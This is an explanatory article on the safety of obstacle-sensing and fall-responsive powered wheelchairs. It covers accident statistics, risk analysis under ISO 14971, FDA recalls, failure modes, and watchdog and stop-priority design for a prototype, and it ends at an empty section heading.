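# Safety of powered wheelchairs that detect obstacles and respond to falls

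## How powered wheelchairs work and how their drivers get hurt

A powered wheelchair runs on battery-powered motors and is usually steered with a joystick. People who cannot walk far and lack the strength to push a manual chair use one at home, at work and in the street. Some powered wheelchairs have sensors and software that can warn of an obstacle, brake before a staircase, steer through a doorway or call for help after the chair topples. These are called smart wheelchairs. The person sitting in the chair is called the driver, even when the software is steering.

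### The parts of the chair

Most powered wheelchairs have two drive motors, one for each large wheel, and no steering axle. When both motors run at the same speed, the chair goes straight. When the left one runs faster, the chair curves right, and when they run in opposite directions, it turns on the spot. Casters, which are small wheels that swivel freely, carry the rest of the weight.

Drivers usually steer with a joystick, pushing it in the direction they want to go and pushing it farther to go faster. Drivers without enough hand control use a joystick under the chin, switches in the headrest, or a tube that they sip and puff on. Some of these inputs give only on-off commands, which makes it hard to creep up to a table or make small corrections in a narrow hallway.

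An electronic controller turns the driver's commands into power for the motors. It also limits acceleration and turning speed, and a clinician or technician can set those limits for the individual driver. Smart wheelchairs commonly add software at this stage that checks the joystick signal against the sensors and passes on a reduced or altered command.

In ordinary driving the motors slow the chair, and separate brakes hold it still. A spring presses each brake on and an electromagnet holds it off, so the brakes engage when power is lost. This keeps a chair with a dead battery from rolling down a ramp, but it also strands the driver until somebody releases the brakes by hand. The batteries, typically two 12-volt units wired together, sit low in the frame, where their weight steadies the chair. On many models motors also tilt, recline or raise the seat, and raising it puts the driver's weight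 higher up.

An adult's powered wheelchair weighs about 150 kg, according to *Development of a New Negative Obstacle Sensor for Augmented Electric Wheelchair*. *Hazardous Object Detection by Using Kinect Sensor in a Handle-Type Electric Wheelchair* gives a maximum speed of 6 km/h for Japan's handle-type chairs, which English speakers would call mobility scooters. Many joystick-steered models sold elsewhere reach about 10 km/h. At 6 km/h (1.67 m/s), a 150 kg chair with an 80 kg driver has ½ × 230 × 1.67² ≈ 320 joules of kinetic energy, nearly three times that of the same person walking at that speed. At 10 km/h, it has close to 900 joules. A chair moving at walking pace can therefore break a bystander's leg or carry its driver over the edge of a step.

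### Four kinds of assistance

Smart wheelchairs differ mainly in how much of the driving the software takes over. In the mildest form, the chair beeps, lights a lamp or shakes the joystick when something is close, and the driver decides how to respond. In a stronger form, the software slows the chair near an obstacle and stops it if necessary. A safety layer is called stop-only if its software can stop the chair but never start or steer it.

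With steering help, the software also adjusts the chair's path, for instance by centring it in a doorway while the driver pushes forward. The driver and software then influence the motion at the same time, which engineers call shared control. In the fourth kind, driving a route, the driver picks a destination and the chair takes itself there. For *Advancements in intelligent wheelchairs* (2025), Haghpanah, Ferland and Panchea searched three databases in July 2024 and found research on route navigation, driver training and offering several ways to control the same chair. They also warned that existing intelligent chairs can raise safety concerns of their own.

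Software errors tend to do more harm when the software has more control over the chair. If a warning fails to sound, the driver still has an ordinary powered wheelchair, and the main danger is that they had come to rely on the warning. A chair that stops for no reason can leave its driver in the middle of a road crossing, and one that steers wrongly can take its driver off a curb they would have avoided. Fall response is separate from all four kinds because it acts after the accident, and a maker could fit it to a chair with no obstacle sensing.

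### Who drives these chairs, and who is refused one

An estimated one wheelchair user in ten has a powered model, according to *SWADAPT1*, the 2021 report on a trial of a driving-assistance module. Common reasons for needing one are cerebral palsy, spinal cord injury, multiple sclerosis, muscular dystrophy and old age. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (2013) describes the older drivers as people who are physically unable to propel a manual chair or use a scooter. Using a national survey of ageing, Nie, Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Falls and Rehabilitation Use in Older Wheelchair Users*, found that use of all types of wheelchair among older Americans rose from 7.2% in 2011 to 10.6% in 2019. In Australia, Dickson, Gohil and Unsworth (2023), in *Powered mobility device use in residential aged care*, expect more powered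 chairs and scooters in care homes and found very little literature on helping residents use them safely.

The driver of a powered wheelchair must work the input device reliably, notice hazards and react to them in time. Clinicians and care homes refuse powered wheelchairs to some people who they think cannot do this, often because of dementia, poor vision or uncontrolled movements. According to the paper on the negative obstacle sensor, people with several such impairments have to rely on a caregiver or relative to move them about, mainly because a lapse of control with such a heavy machine can end in a collision or a fall down a staircase or off a sidewalk.

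### How drivers get hurt

In a tip-over, the chair itself falls sideways, forward or backward. In a fall from the chair, the driver leaves the seat and lands on the ground, while the chair may stay upright. Many falls happen during transfers, when the driver moves between the parked chair and a bed, toilet or car. The remaining accidents are collisions with vehicles, people and furniture. Researchers often combine several of these categories, and often combine manual chairs, powered chairs and scooters, so a headline percentage may cover more than one kind of accident or device.

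*SWADAPT1* cites the best-known national count, 100,000 accidents among wheelchair users in the United States, double the number for 1991. The figure comes from a 2006 analysis of injuries that emergency departments treated in 2003. Such records leave out accidents that don't send anyone to hospital, such as a fall at home after which a neighbour helps the driver up. They also can't show an individual's risk without the number of users and the hours they spend in their wheelchairs.

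Following a group over time gives a better measure of individual risk. Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Wheelchair-related falls in veterans with spinal cord injury residing in the community*, enrolled 702 people through three US veterans' hospitals and contacted them every month for a year. Of the 659 who finished, 204 (31%) reported a total of 553 falls, and 95 (14%) were injured. A conference abstract on the same cohort, *Injuries from Falls among Veterans with Spinal Cord Injury (SCI)* (2008), reports that 164 of the falls, or about three in ten, involved an injury. The abstract's definition of a wheelchair fall includes both tip-overs and drops to the ground.

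The cohort does not represent today's powered-chair drivers well. Its registry entry, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Epidemiology and Cost of Falls in Veterans With Spinal Cord Injury*, shows that 96% were men and 62% used manual chairs. The study also excluded people who depended on a ventilator, who are among the most likely to need a powered chair. Other samples give higher rates. *Perspectives of wheelchair users with spinal cord injury on fall circumstances* (Singh, Scovil and colleagues, 2020) cites a pooled estimate that 69% of wheelchair users with spinal cord injury fall each year (confidence interval 60% to 76%). Nie and colleagues found falls reported for 56.1% of 417 older wheelchair users living in the community. Differences in age, the definition of a fall and how often researchers ask about falls probably explain much of the variation.

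The highest fall rate in circulation, 96% over 12 months, comes from an online survey of 156 people described in 2024 by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Fear of falling, fall-related injuries haunt full-time wheelchair, motorized scooter users*. Of those who had fallen, 74% had been injured and 94.6% were afraid of falling again. But the researchers were reusing data from an earlier project that had admitted only people with at least one fall in the previous three years, so the 96% applies to people with a history of falls, not to wheelchair users in general. The median age was 33, and the sample included both wheelchair and scooter users.

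The same group has since built a questionnaire about fear of falling, the Fall Concerns Scale for People Who Use Wheelchairs and Scooters. The Disability, Participation, and Quality of Life Laboratory's *Development, Reliability, and Validity Assessment of a Fall Concerns Scale* describes it as a screening tool for clinicians. The researchers think a single yes-or-no question about fear misses a lot, so the scale asks about many activities separately. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Falls are prevalent concern among people who use wheelchairs, scooters* (2026) reports that, of 137 full-time wheelchair and scooter users surveyed with the scale, more than 98% had some concern about falling and 68% had been injured in a fall within the past year. That injury rate is nearly five times the veterans' 14%. Some of the gap may reflect younger people taking more risks (the median age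 was 34), but a difference this large suggests that the sample also leaned toward people who fall often. The laboratory is now recruiting for *Validation and Clinical Interpretation of the Fall Concerns Scale* (2026), which will survey people three times over six months.

### Powered chairs against manual ones

Few researchers separate powered-wheelchair accidents from manual ones, and those who do disagree. *SWADAPT1* attributes 25% of wheelchair accidents to the 10% of users who have powered models. If both numbers are right, a powered-chair user has on average (25/10) ÷ (75/90) = 3 times as many accidents as a manual user. But the two percentages come from different sources, and people in powered chairs tend to have more severe impairments, so the ratio doesn't show that powered chairs cause more accidents.

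Two small studies found opposite results on whether powered-wheelchair users are more likely to fall than manual-wheelchair users. Rice, Kalron and colleagues (2017), in *Fall prevalence in people with multiple sclerosis who use wheelchairs and scooters*, surveyed 44 people and found that 66.7% of those with a powered wheelchair had fallen while using it, compared with 37.5% of those with a manual one. Singh and colleagues tracked 32 people with spinal cord injury for six months, and 4 of the 9 powered-chair users fell, compared with 13 of the 23 manual users. If one more powered-chair user had fallen in that study, the two rates would have been nearly equal.

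Erickson and colleagues (2016), in *The dynamics of electric powered wheelchair sideways tips and falls*, note that powered chairs rarely tip when crossing low obstacles. They are more likely to tip sideways, and those accidents more often need medical attention. A driver without a belt can also fall out of an upright chair when it stops or jolts unexpectedly. A smart wheelchair can cause this kind of fall when it stops automatically.

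Erickson and colleagues also write that over 87% of wheelchair users tip or fall within three years, but they seem to have mistaken a share of accidents for a share of users. For *Wheelchair-Related Accidents* (2011), Chen and colleagues interviewed 95 active manual and powered wheelchair users about the previous three years. Only 54.7% of them had had an accident, and tips and falls made up 87.8% of the 74 accidents they reported.

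*Falls Among Wheelchair and Scooter Users with Multiple Sclerosis* (Rice, Abou and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of powered-wheelchair users in which most needed help to get up after a fall and 15% lay on the ground for at least ten minutes.

### How much of the harm obstacle sensing could reach

Sweden has the most useful data on this, because Carlsson and Lundälv (2019), in *Acute injuries resulting from accidents involving powered mobility devices (PMDs)*, looked only at powered devices, though they included scooters. They analysed 743 accidents from the national traffic accident database, of which 427 involved no other party and 316 were collisions. Among the single accidents, 71% were tip-overs and 16% were falls from the device. A difference in ground level, typically a curb, caused 34% of the single accidents. Cars, trucks or buses were involved in 67% of the collisions. Applying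 those percentages to the counts gives the following breakdown.

| Accident | Approximate number | Share of 743 | Could obstacle or drop-off sensing help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, at a difference in ground level | 145 | 20% | Often, if the chair detects the edge in time |
| Single, any other cause | 282 | 38% | Seldom |
| Collision with a car, truck or bus | 212 | 28% | Sometimes; a chair that stops can still be hit |
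| Any other collision | 104 | 14% | Often |

The two rows marked "often" add up to about a third. That is roughly the most that sensing could prevent in traffic, and only if the sensors work and the driver never overrides them. Sensing might also prevent some collisions with motor vehicles, but a chair moving at walking pace can do little to get out of a car's way.

The share is smaller indoors. In the 2017 multiple sclerosis survey, 87.5% of the falls happened at home. Using the toilet, transferring, walking a short distance and reaching for something accounted for 22 of the 36 answers about the latest fall, and an obstacle sensor would not have helped with any of these. Singh and colleagues recorded only seven falls among powered-chair users. Two happened in doorways and one on an incline, while the others involved transfers, a change of position and a flight of stairs on foot. Accidental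 contact caused only 6.8% of the accidents that Chen and colleagues collected, although some of their tips and falls may have begun at an unseen edge. Falls during transfers caused 8.1% of the 770 wheelchair-related deaths reported to US regulators between 1973 and 1987, according to *Design and User Evaluation of a Wheelchair Mounted Robotic Assisted Transfer Device*.

This is partly because powered wheelchairs spend little of the day moving. The SCIRE Project's *Characteristics of Power Wheelchair Use* summarises a 2008 study in which drivers covered an average of 1.9 km a day. That distance takes 19 minutes at 6 km/h and just under an hour at a cautious 2 km/h. For the rest of the day the driver is sitting, reaching, leaning or getting in and out. Based on the indoor and outdoor evidence, obstacle and drop-off sensing could probably prevent less than a quarter of all falls and collisions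 among powered-chair drivers, though the indoor samples are too small to support a firm number.

These figures leave out people whom clinicians have refused a powered wheelchair. If a clinician lets such a person drive because the chair has sensors, the number of accidents may go up, but the person can now go places without waiting for someone to push them.

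## What can fail, and how to list it

Accident figures show how drivers get hurt, but seldom whether a part of the chair failed first, or which one. To protect drivers, engineers need a list of everything that could go wrong, including failures nobody has reported yet. Medical device makers usually build this list under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, last revised in 2019.

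### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes somebody to a hazard. Severity measures how bad the harm could be, and risk combines severity with the probability that the harm will occur.

A recall of Permobil's M3 powered wheelchair shows how a hazard, a hazardous situation and a harm are related. In the United States, a recall often means a repair or a software update, not the return of the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there, sorts recalls into three classes, of which Class I is the most serious. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Permobil M3 Corpus Power Wheelchair* (2026), 140 chairs had firmware (software stored in the chair's own electronics)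 that did not limit the speed once the seat was raised more than 50 mm. The hazard is a moving chair whose weight sits high. The hazardous situation is a fast turn or a hard stop with the seat raised. The harm is any injury to the driver when the chair tips over or throws them out, such as a broken hip.

In the standard's guidance, the probability of harm is P1, the probability that the hazardous situation arises, multiplied by P2, the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose each M3 driver took one fast turn a week with the seat raised, and one such turn in 10,000 ended in an injury. Both numbers are invented. The expected number of injuries would be 52 × 1/10,000 = 0.0052 per chair per year, or about 0.7 a year across all 140 chairs.

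ISO 14971 sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the manufacturer must choose and justify its own criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to design the hazard out, then add protection such as an automatic speed limit, and only then rely on warnings and training. It must also check whether each added protection creates new hazards. This check is a large part of the work for a smart wheelchair, because obstacle sensing is itself a protection.

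### Working upward from the parts

Engineers can look for hazards by starting with an accident, such as a chair going down a staircase, and asking what could lead to it. They can also start with a part and ask what happens if it fails, which is called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy report, recommends combining the two methods but notes that any analysis may miss some hazards.

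*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) divides an FMEA into four steps. The team sets the scope, lists the ways each component can fail, works out the effects and possible causes of each failure, and scores each failure for severity, frequency and the chance of detecting it. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number.

On the usual 1-to-10 scales for severity, occurrence and detection, where 10 for detection means that nobody is likely to notice the fault in time, a cracked caster might score 8 × 4 × 9 = 288 and an unplugged joystick 5 × 4 × 1 = 20. A runaway motor (10 × 2 × 3) and a silent horn (3 × 4 × 5) would both score 60, so a team that ranks by score alone could fix the horn first. ISO 14971 doesn't treat detection as a separate factor. Detection matters there only because a chair that detects a fault in time can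 lower the probability of harm, so a runaway motor keeps its full severity however easy it is to detect.

An FMEA also tends to miss accidents in which every part works. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, can find some of these. The analysts write down each condition that ought to hold and change it with guide words such as "no" or "other than". *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) applies the method to a robot that helps patients stand up and walk. One condition is that the battery holds enough charge to lift the patient and help them sit down again. Under "no", the charge is too low, but the robot starts lifting anyway and stops partway, and the patient may fall. Under "other than", the charge is sufficient, but the robot misreads it and refuses to start. The analysts expected this to confuse the patient but not injure them. The same fault would need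 a higher severity score in a powered wheelchair, because a chair that wrongly refuses to move can strand its driver outdoors.

### Failures in the ordinary parts of the chair

A joystick can disconnect, or it can drift, signaling a small push when nobody is touching it. Disconnection is easier to catch because the signal vanishes, while a drifting signal looks like an ordinary command. A software error can have the same effect as drift. The Belgian company mo-Vis makes replacement joysticks for wheelchairs, and some of its firmware could ignore the neutral position, making the chair move unexpectedly. The FDA's *Electrical Wheelchair Component Correction* reports one injury and no deaths, and identifies the joysticks by serial number without giving a total. The FDA put this 2025 recall in its most serious class, but mo-Vis advised customers to install the firmware update at the joystick's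 next annual maintenance, so some drivers could have kept the fault for months.

The controller sets each motor's power by rapidly switching the battery current on and off. The fraction of time the current is on is the duty cycle. If the output sticks on, the motor keeps running after the driver lets go. *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2025) reports an expert's predictions for various faults in an e-bike's motor control. Several would stop the motor, but one would push the duty cycle to its maximum and another would make the motor run faster than commanded. A powered wheelchair has a motor for each large wheel, so one stuck output swings the chair around the other wheel. If the wheels are 0.5 m apart and the stuck one runs at 1.67 m/s (6 km/h), a full turn takes 2π × 0.5 / 1.67 ≈ 1.9 seconds, and the driver's feet sweep around at the front.

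Brakes can fail to hold, which lets a parked chair roll down a ramp, or they can engage unexpectedly. Pride Mobility recalled Quantum Rehab chairs in June 2026 for the second fault. If the driver had answered a maintenance reminder with "Remind Me Later", the message could reappear during driving and make the parking brake stop the chair, which could throw the driver out. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Quantum Rehab* (2026) lists 1,102 chairs and gives no count of injuries. The FDA entry for a second model gives the same number, so it is probably the total for the whole recall, and adding the entries would overstate it. Dealers are to install new software, and until then drivers should switch the reminder feature off.

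Wheels and casters wear out and sometimes break. In *Community-based wheelchair caster failures call for improvements in quality* (2021), Mhatre, Pearlman and colleagues analysed 6,470 caster failures that US repair technicians had logged on manual and powered chairs. They classed a fractured wheel or a bent part as high-risk, because either can tip the chair, and a bad bearing or worn tyre as low-risk. Among powered chairs, the high-risk share rose from 15% in the simplest group to 36% in the group with the most functions, which people also use outdoors more. The registry leaves out chairs whose casters never failed, so these percentages don't show how often casters fail. Mhatre and colleagues add that US insurers do not pay for preventive maintenance, so a technician may see a caster only after it has broken.

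A battery can run flat, or age so that the gauge reads too high and the chair stops before reaching home. It can also overheat or catch fire, for instance after a short circuit or use of the wrong charger. These failures are unusually severe because many drivers cannot get out of the chair by themselves.

The wiring of the chair can also act as an antenna for strong radio transmitters, and the controller may treat the stray voltage as a command. Chairs with a radio link also face deliberate interference. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Expose WHILL Wheelchair Safety Risks via Remote Hacking* describes how security researchers took control of an electric wheelchair through a Bluetooth link that did not check who was connecting. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1827-2026* (2026) lists the resulting Class I recall, which began in December 2025 and covers one WHILL model, the Model F.

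### Software, sensors and add-ons

A software fault, unlike wear, is present from the first day in every chair with the faulty version, so analysts often set its probability at 1 and estimate only how often drivers will run into it. The firmware in Permobil's M5 lacked some of the logic that should prevent driving in certain conditions, so the chair could drive when it shouldn't and might become unstable. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MS Corpus Power Wheelchair* (2026) lists 715 chairs and gives no number of injuries. Permobil sent the correction over the mobile phone network and warned customers not to use the chair during installation, though being without the chair is a small hazard for someone who depends on it. The company told customers in June 2025, but the FDA did not post the recall until July 2026. For the M3 recall the delay was more than two years, so a search of the FDA's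 recall records in 2025 for known hazards of raised seats would have missed it.

A sensor can stop sending readings, or it can keep sending readings that no longer match the surroundings. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, measured the first kind of failure. Their prototype is a small-scale chassis that a remote helper can drive, and it carries an inertial sensor, a chip that measures acceleration and rotation to estimate tilt. On rough ground, vibration shook a wire loose and the sensor delivered only 41 of 100 expected samples, with one gap of 2.06 seconds. A chair moving at 6 km/h covers 3.4 m in that time. Soldering the connection fixed the fault.

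A blocked sensor is harder to notice if it keeps sending data. When Chandra and colleagues covered the window of their laser rangefinder with a thin film, the share of valid readings straight ahead fell by about a quarter, though the targets also differed between tests. No scan lost the view ahead completely. A check that only confirms data are arriving would have passed the sensor.

An add-on can introduce faults where it connects to another maker's wheelchair. Chandra and colleagues designed electronics that send a chair's existing controller voltages imitating its joystick. They have tested this only with hobby motors and call it the most important unproven claim in their work, because a commercial controller might treat the signal as a fault and prevent the chair from driving. A controller that accepts the signal poses a worse risk, because it may no longer be able to distinguish the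 user's joystick input from a fault in the add-on.

An intermittent electrical connection between the speed dial and the motor of the SmartDrive MX2+, which attaches to a manual wheelchair, could prevent the motor from stopping or make it start by itself. Medical Design & Development's *Recalled Speed Control Could Cause Wheelchairs to Drive on Their Own* reported 13 injuries at the time of an earlier recall in 2025, which covered part of the production. According to the FDA's *Recall Alert*, Max Mobility/Permobil recalled every dial that August, including those supplied as replacements, and had by then reported two serious injuries. The replacements had the same design, so installing one could not remove the fault. RegDataLab's *Z-2538-2025 Class I Ongoing* (2025) lists 25,389 units for just one version of the dial.

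### Misuse, and hazards that assistance creates

ISO 14971 also covers misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen. Drivers hang a shopping bag in front of a sensor, leave the belt undone, carry a child on their lap or try a curb that is too high for the chair. A helper may forget to re-engage the brakes after pushing the chair by hand. A warning in the manual doesn't take such misuse off the list, because the standard ranks warnings last among the ways to reduce risk.

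Assistance adds hazards that an ordinary powered wheelchair doesn't have. The chair may stop in the middle of a road crossing because it detects a puff of exhaust or a wet leaf. It may fail to move out of a crowded lift because something is close on every side. Drivers may leave the override on if they get many false stops, or stop watching for steps if they get few.

A rough calculation shows how often the road-crossing case could come up. HME News' *New research could strengthen case for PWC repair reform* describes a study of Permobil chairs that report their own use. In 2022 US drivers covered an average of 1,365 m a day and used their chairs on 301 days, or about 411 km a year if the daily figure refers to days of use. If a driver crosses two roads a day, each 7 m wide, the crossings make up 14 m of the 1,365 m, or 1%. If the chair made one false stop per kilometre, spread evenly, it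 would make about 411 false stops a year, about four of them in the road, which gives an estimate of P1. P2 depends on the traffic and on how quickly the driver can get moving again, and it could be far higher at night than by day.

### Repair surveys and accident reports

Surveys of users give the clearest picture of how often chairs break down. Toro, Worobey and colleagues surveyed 591 people with spinal cord injury who used a manual or powered wheelchair for more than 40 hours a week. In the previous six months, 377 of them (63.8%) had needed at least one repair and 69 (12%) had been stranded. Harvard Health's *Millions rely on wheelchairs for mobility, but repair delays are hurting users* reports from the same survey that, among powered-chair users who had needed a single repair, 29% of the problems were in the electrical system and 27% in the power and control system. The survey used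 a convenience sample, and a repair can be anything from a torn armrest to a failed motor.

Some drivers also keep using a faulty chair while they wait for a repair, and others stay at home. Worobey, Canter and colleagues (2025), in *Wheelchair Repairs*, surveyed 301 people with spinal cord injury who had reported a repair. The median wait was 14 days, and 14% had had none of their repairs completed. Assuming that faults are fixed immediately is therefore too optimistic, and a second fault may well occur before the first is repaired.

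Reports to regulators add rarer and more serious events. *Wheelchair safety* reviewed 651 records that the FDA received between 1975 and 1993 and found 368 injuries, 21 of them fatal. US regulators recorded 770 wheelchair-related deaths between 1973 and 1987, which suggests that most fatal accidents never entered the FDA's files, even if the two counts define a wheelchair death differently. More recently, the *AWARE* project at Ohio State University's RED Lab has traced fifty deaths in FDA reports from the type of wheelchair through the root cause to the outcome. Such case histories help a team find failures missing from its list.

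Adverse event reports are much less useful for estimating how often something fails. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, such as chair-years or kilometres, and the reports give neither number reliably. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that under-reporting, inaccurate reports and missing information on use make it impossible to determine incidence or cause from its reports alone. The FDA also lets makers of powered wheelchairs combine malfunctions of the same kind in a summary report, so one report may cover many events.

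Report totals can also jump for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the chairs are. BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* (2026), a software vendor's tally of FDA data on powered wheelchairs, lists 1,146 reports for the two years to June 2026, up from 355 in the two years before. Malfunctions rose from 116 to 875, while injuries went from 230 to 261 and deaths from 9 to 8. The code "Failure to Shut Off" appears 854 times. That matches the fault in the SmartDrive dial, which the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Smart Drive MX2 SpeedControl Dial* (2025) lists under powered wheelchairs although people use it on manual ones, so most of the increase probably comes from this one accessory. Reports on the FDA's *TPLC* page for manual wheelchairs also rose, from 138 in 2025 to 3,060 in 2026, but manual chairs are unlikely to have become 22 times as dangerous in a year.

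In Britain, by contrast, reports of powered wheelchairs tipping fell from 22 in 2018 to 2 in 2023. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, released these counts in reply to an information request (*FOI 23/961*, 2024). It cautions against calculating an incidence from them, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many people use the devices. A manufacturer whose chairs record the distance they travel could supply the missing measure of use, but it would still need a way to learn of every failure.

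### Six failure modes worked through

Some faults do no harm until a second one occurs. A parking brake that has lost its grip goes unnoticed on level floors, and the driver may discover it only on a steep ramp. The team should therefore record what each check would miss as well as what it would catch. Chandra and colleagues list how their prototype should detect and respond to each fault they considered, but most of these checks exist only as specifications. They plan to add an outside watchdog, a timer that should force a safe state when expected signals stop arriving. They mark as an open design gap that the watchdog may not cut the power if the small computer responsible for safety crashes with its "motors on" signal stuck.

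The table below applies the method to a typical smart wheelchair with two drive motors and software that can stop the chair.

| Failure mode | Effect on the driver | How the chair or a person could detect it | What remains undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick signals a push after release | Chair creeps or drives off by itself | Two independent position sensors in the joystick disagree; signal is off-centre at switch-on | Drift too small to trip the check; an error in the software that reads both sensors |
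| Controller output to one motor sticks on | Chair swings around the other wheel, possibly into people or off an edge | Measured wheel speed or motor current does not match the command | A frozen processor, if the same processor does the checking |
| Parking brake no longer grips | Chair rolls after stopping on a slope | Wheels turn while the chair should be parked | Worn brake surfaces, as long as the chair parks on level ground; an electrical test of the brake coil does not reveal them |
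| Caster wheel cracks | Chair pitches or tips, and the driver may fall out | A technician or helper inspects the wheel; the driver feels a wobble | Most cracks that start between inspections |
| Battery gauge reads too high | Chair stops far from home, possibly in a road | Voltage drops more than expected under load | An ageing battery that passes on flat ground and fails on a cold day or a long hill |
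| Obstacle sensor goes blind but keeps sending data | Chair does not slow, and a driver who relies on it hits the obstacle | A second sensor disagrees; the sensor fails to register a surface that is always there, such as the floor | Partial dirt; a bag or mud that covers both sensors; a blind spot that the reference surface does not test |

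## What the chair should do when a part fails

Detecting a fault protects the driver only if the chair then does something safer than continuing to drive. Engineers call the condition a machine should enter after a fault its safe state. For a powered wheelchair, this usually means standing still with the brakes on.

Designers normally plan for one fault at a time. ISO 7176-14 (ISO, 2022), the standard for the power and control systems of powered wheelchairs and scooters, defines a single fault condition as one in which a single means of reducing a risk is defective or a single abnormal condition is present. Examples include a broken joystick wire and a failed brake. Planning for pairs of faults would take far more work, since a chair with 40 possible faults has 780 possible pairs. Planning for one fault at a time is adequate only if the chair or a person detects each fault, such as a worn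 parking brake, before the next one occurs.

### Cutting the power or slowing down first

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, summarises three stop categories from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop slows the machine under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop slows the machine under control and leaves the power on.

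Cutting the power stops a powered wheelchair abruptly, because its spring-loaded brakes grip as soon as the current stops. Cooper (1998), in *Braking Electric-Powered Wheelchairs*, measured stopping distances for eight chairs with a crash-test dummy in the seat. The chairs stopped in 1.66 m on average after the joystick was released and in 0.89 m after the power was cut. From the same speed, the shorter stop requires nearly twice the average deceleration. The dummy fell out most often when it had neither a seat belt nor legrests.

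A category 1 stop is therefore gentler, but it needs a working controller. If the controller has failed, cutting the power may be the only way to stop the chair, and the designer has to accept the jolt. A jolt is harder to justify when no part has failed. In some Quantum Rehab chairs, a software error meant that a maintenance reminder could brake a moving chair and throw the driver out. The FDA adds that the same reminder could crash the control system of a stationary chair and leave it in "pre-operational mode", presumably unable to drive.

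### Treating silence as a reason to stop

A poor connection in the recalled SmartDrive dial could leave the motor running because losing the signal did not reliably stop it. According to the FDA, the dial had this design flaw since it went on sale in April 2022, and the company replaced the dials with a different type of switch.

A watchdog is a timer that stops the motor when it runs out. A regular message, often called a heartbeat, keeps resetting the timer, so the chair halts if a cut cable or a crashed program interrupts the messages.

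The watchdog should not run on the computer it supervises, because a crash could stop both. Software that interprets camera images or streams video runs on a general-purpose operating system, which has a lot of code that can stall. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, address this with a capable but untrusted controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup when the machine gets close to danger. They tested this on a small rover, where the monitor can limit speed and distance from obstacles. On a stop-only wheelchair, the backup does little except halt the chair, so it is easier to check.

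Fitting two identical main computers would help less. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies remain vulnerable to the same design faults. The patent *Mobility device control system* describes redundant processors and a "voting" procedure to choose between their values. Voting can overrule one processor with a broken part, but processors that all run the same faulty program will produce the same wrong answer.

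Nesti and colleagues put both controllers on one chip and separate them with software, because separate computers add size, weight and power consumption. A powered wheelchair already carries large batteries, so a small extra processor is a minor burden. In AVD, the remotely driven prototype by Chandra and colleagues, the safety processor, the inertial sensor and a small motor for turning a camera together cost US$17 of the US$335 parts list.

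### Who may move the chair, and who may stop it

AVD's main computer reads the sensors, handles four camera streams and passes on the commands of a remote operator, a helper who drives the chair over the internet. Its safety processor runs a single loop of code with no file system or network software, and it alone drives the motors. Chandra and colleagues rank the sources of commands in a fixed order:

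1. The emergency stop button, which the driver or an attendant can press. The stop lasts until somebody physically releases the button.
2. The stop-only sensing layer, which may also apply the brake and alert the remote operator, but may not set the chair moving again after a stop. Its trigger is an obstacle less than 50 cm away in the direction of travel.
3. The driver's joystick, which blocks remote commands as soon as it moves and for a set time afterwards.
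4. The remote operator, whose commands count only while they are fresh.

The driver can always overrule the remote operator, which protects them from an operator who sees the scene through a camera and with a delay. It also means a drifting joystick could lock the operator out. The driver cannot overrule the sensing layer, so a wet leaf 40 cm ahead could keep the chair from moving forward. The driver should still be able to back away, because the trigger applies only in the direction of travel. Whether the driver also needs an override is a separate design question.

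The emergency stop has the top rank, but its button only signals the safety processor. The prototype has no separate wiring that would let the button cut motor power. If the processor froze with the motors on, pressing the button might do nothing. The joystick also depends on that processor, so a crash could remove both of the driver's controls.

### What half a second costs

The main computer is meant to send the safety processor a message every 100 ms. Each message carries a sequence number, a time stamp, the requested speed and turning rate, and a checksum for detecting garbled data. The safety processor discards any message whose sequence number is not higher than the previous one, so a repeated or out-of-order command cannot move the chair. After 500 ms without a valid message, the processor puts the drive in neutral, and after 1,500 ms it applies the brake.

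The chair travels 0.28 m at 2 km/h (0.56 m/s), or 0.83 m at 6 km/h (1.67 m/s), in the 500 ms before it goes into neutral. It then needs more distance to slow down. If neutral failed to slow the chair at all, it would cover 0.83 m at 2 km/h or 2.5 m at 6 km/h by the time the brake engaged.

This delay matters most when the main computer freezes, because the laser rangefinder plugs into that computer. The safety processor would then receive no warning of a wall ahead, and only the missing heartbeats would trigger a stop. If the computer froze just as the wall came within the 50 cm stop zone, a chair moving at 2 km/h would have 0.22 m left to stop, and one moving at 6 km/h would hit the wall before the drive went into neutral. Chandra and colleagues intend AVD for speeds below 2 km/h. A faster chair would need a shorter timeout or a longer stop zone.

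Chandra and colleagues allowed a limit of three to five missed heartbeats and chose five. With a limit of three, the chair would travel 0.17 m at 2 km/h, or 0.50 m at 6 km/h, before switching to neutral, but it would stop without cause more often than with five. If the link carried 36,000 messages an hour and lost 1% of them at random, three losses in a row would occur about once every 28 hours of driving, and five in a row about once every 280,000 hours. Real losses tend to come in bursts, such as from a loose plug, so the longer limit would help less than these figures suggest.

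A watchdog also misses some faults. Each message that arrives resets the timer, so a link that regularly lost three messages out of four would never trip it. A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. The program that reads the rangefinder could freeze while the heartbeat continued, so the AVD design separately checks the age of each sensor's data.

### What Chandra and colleagues planned, and what they tested

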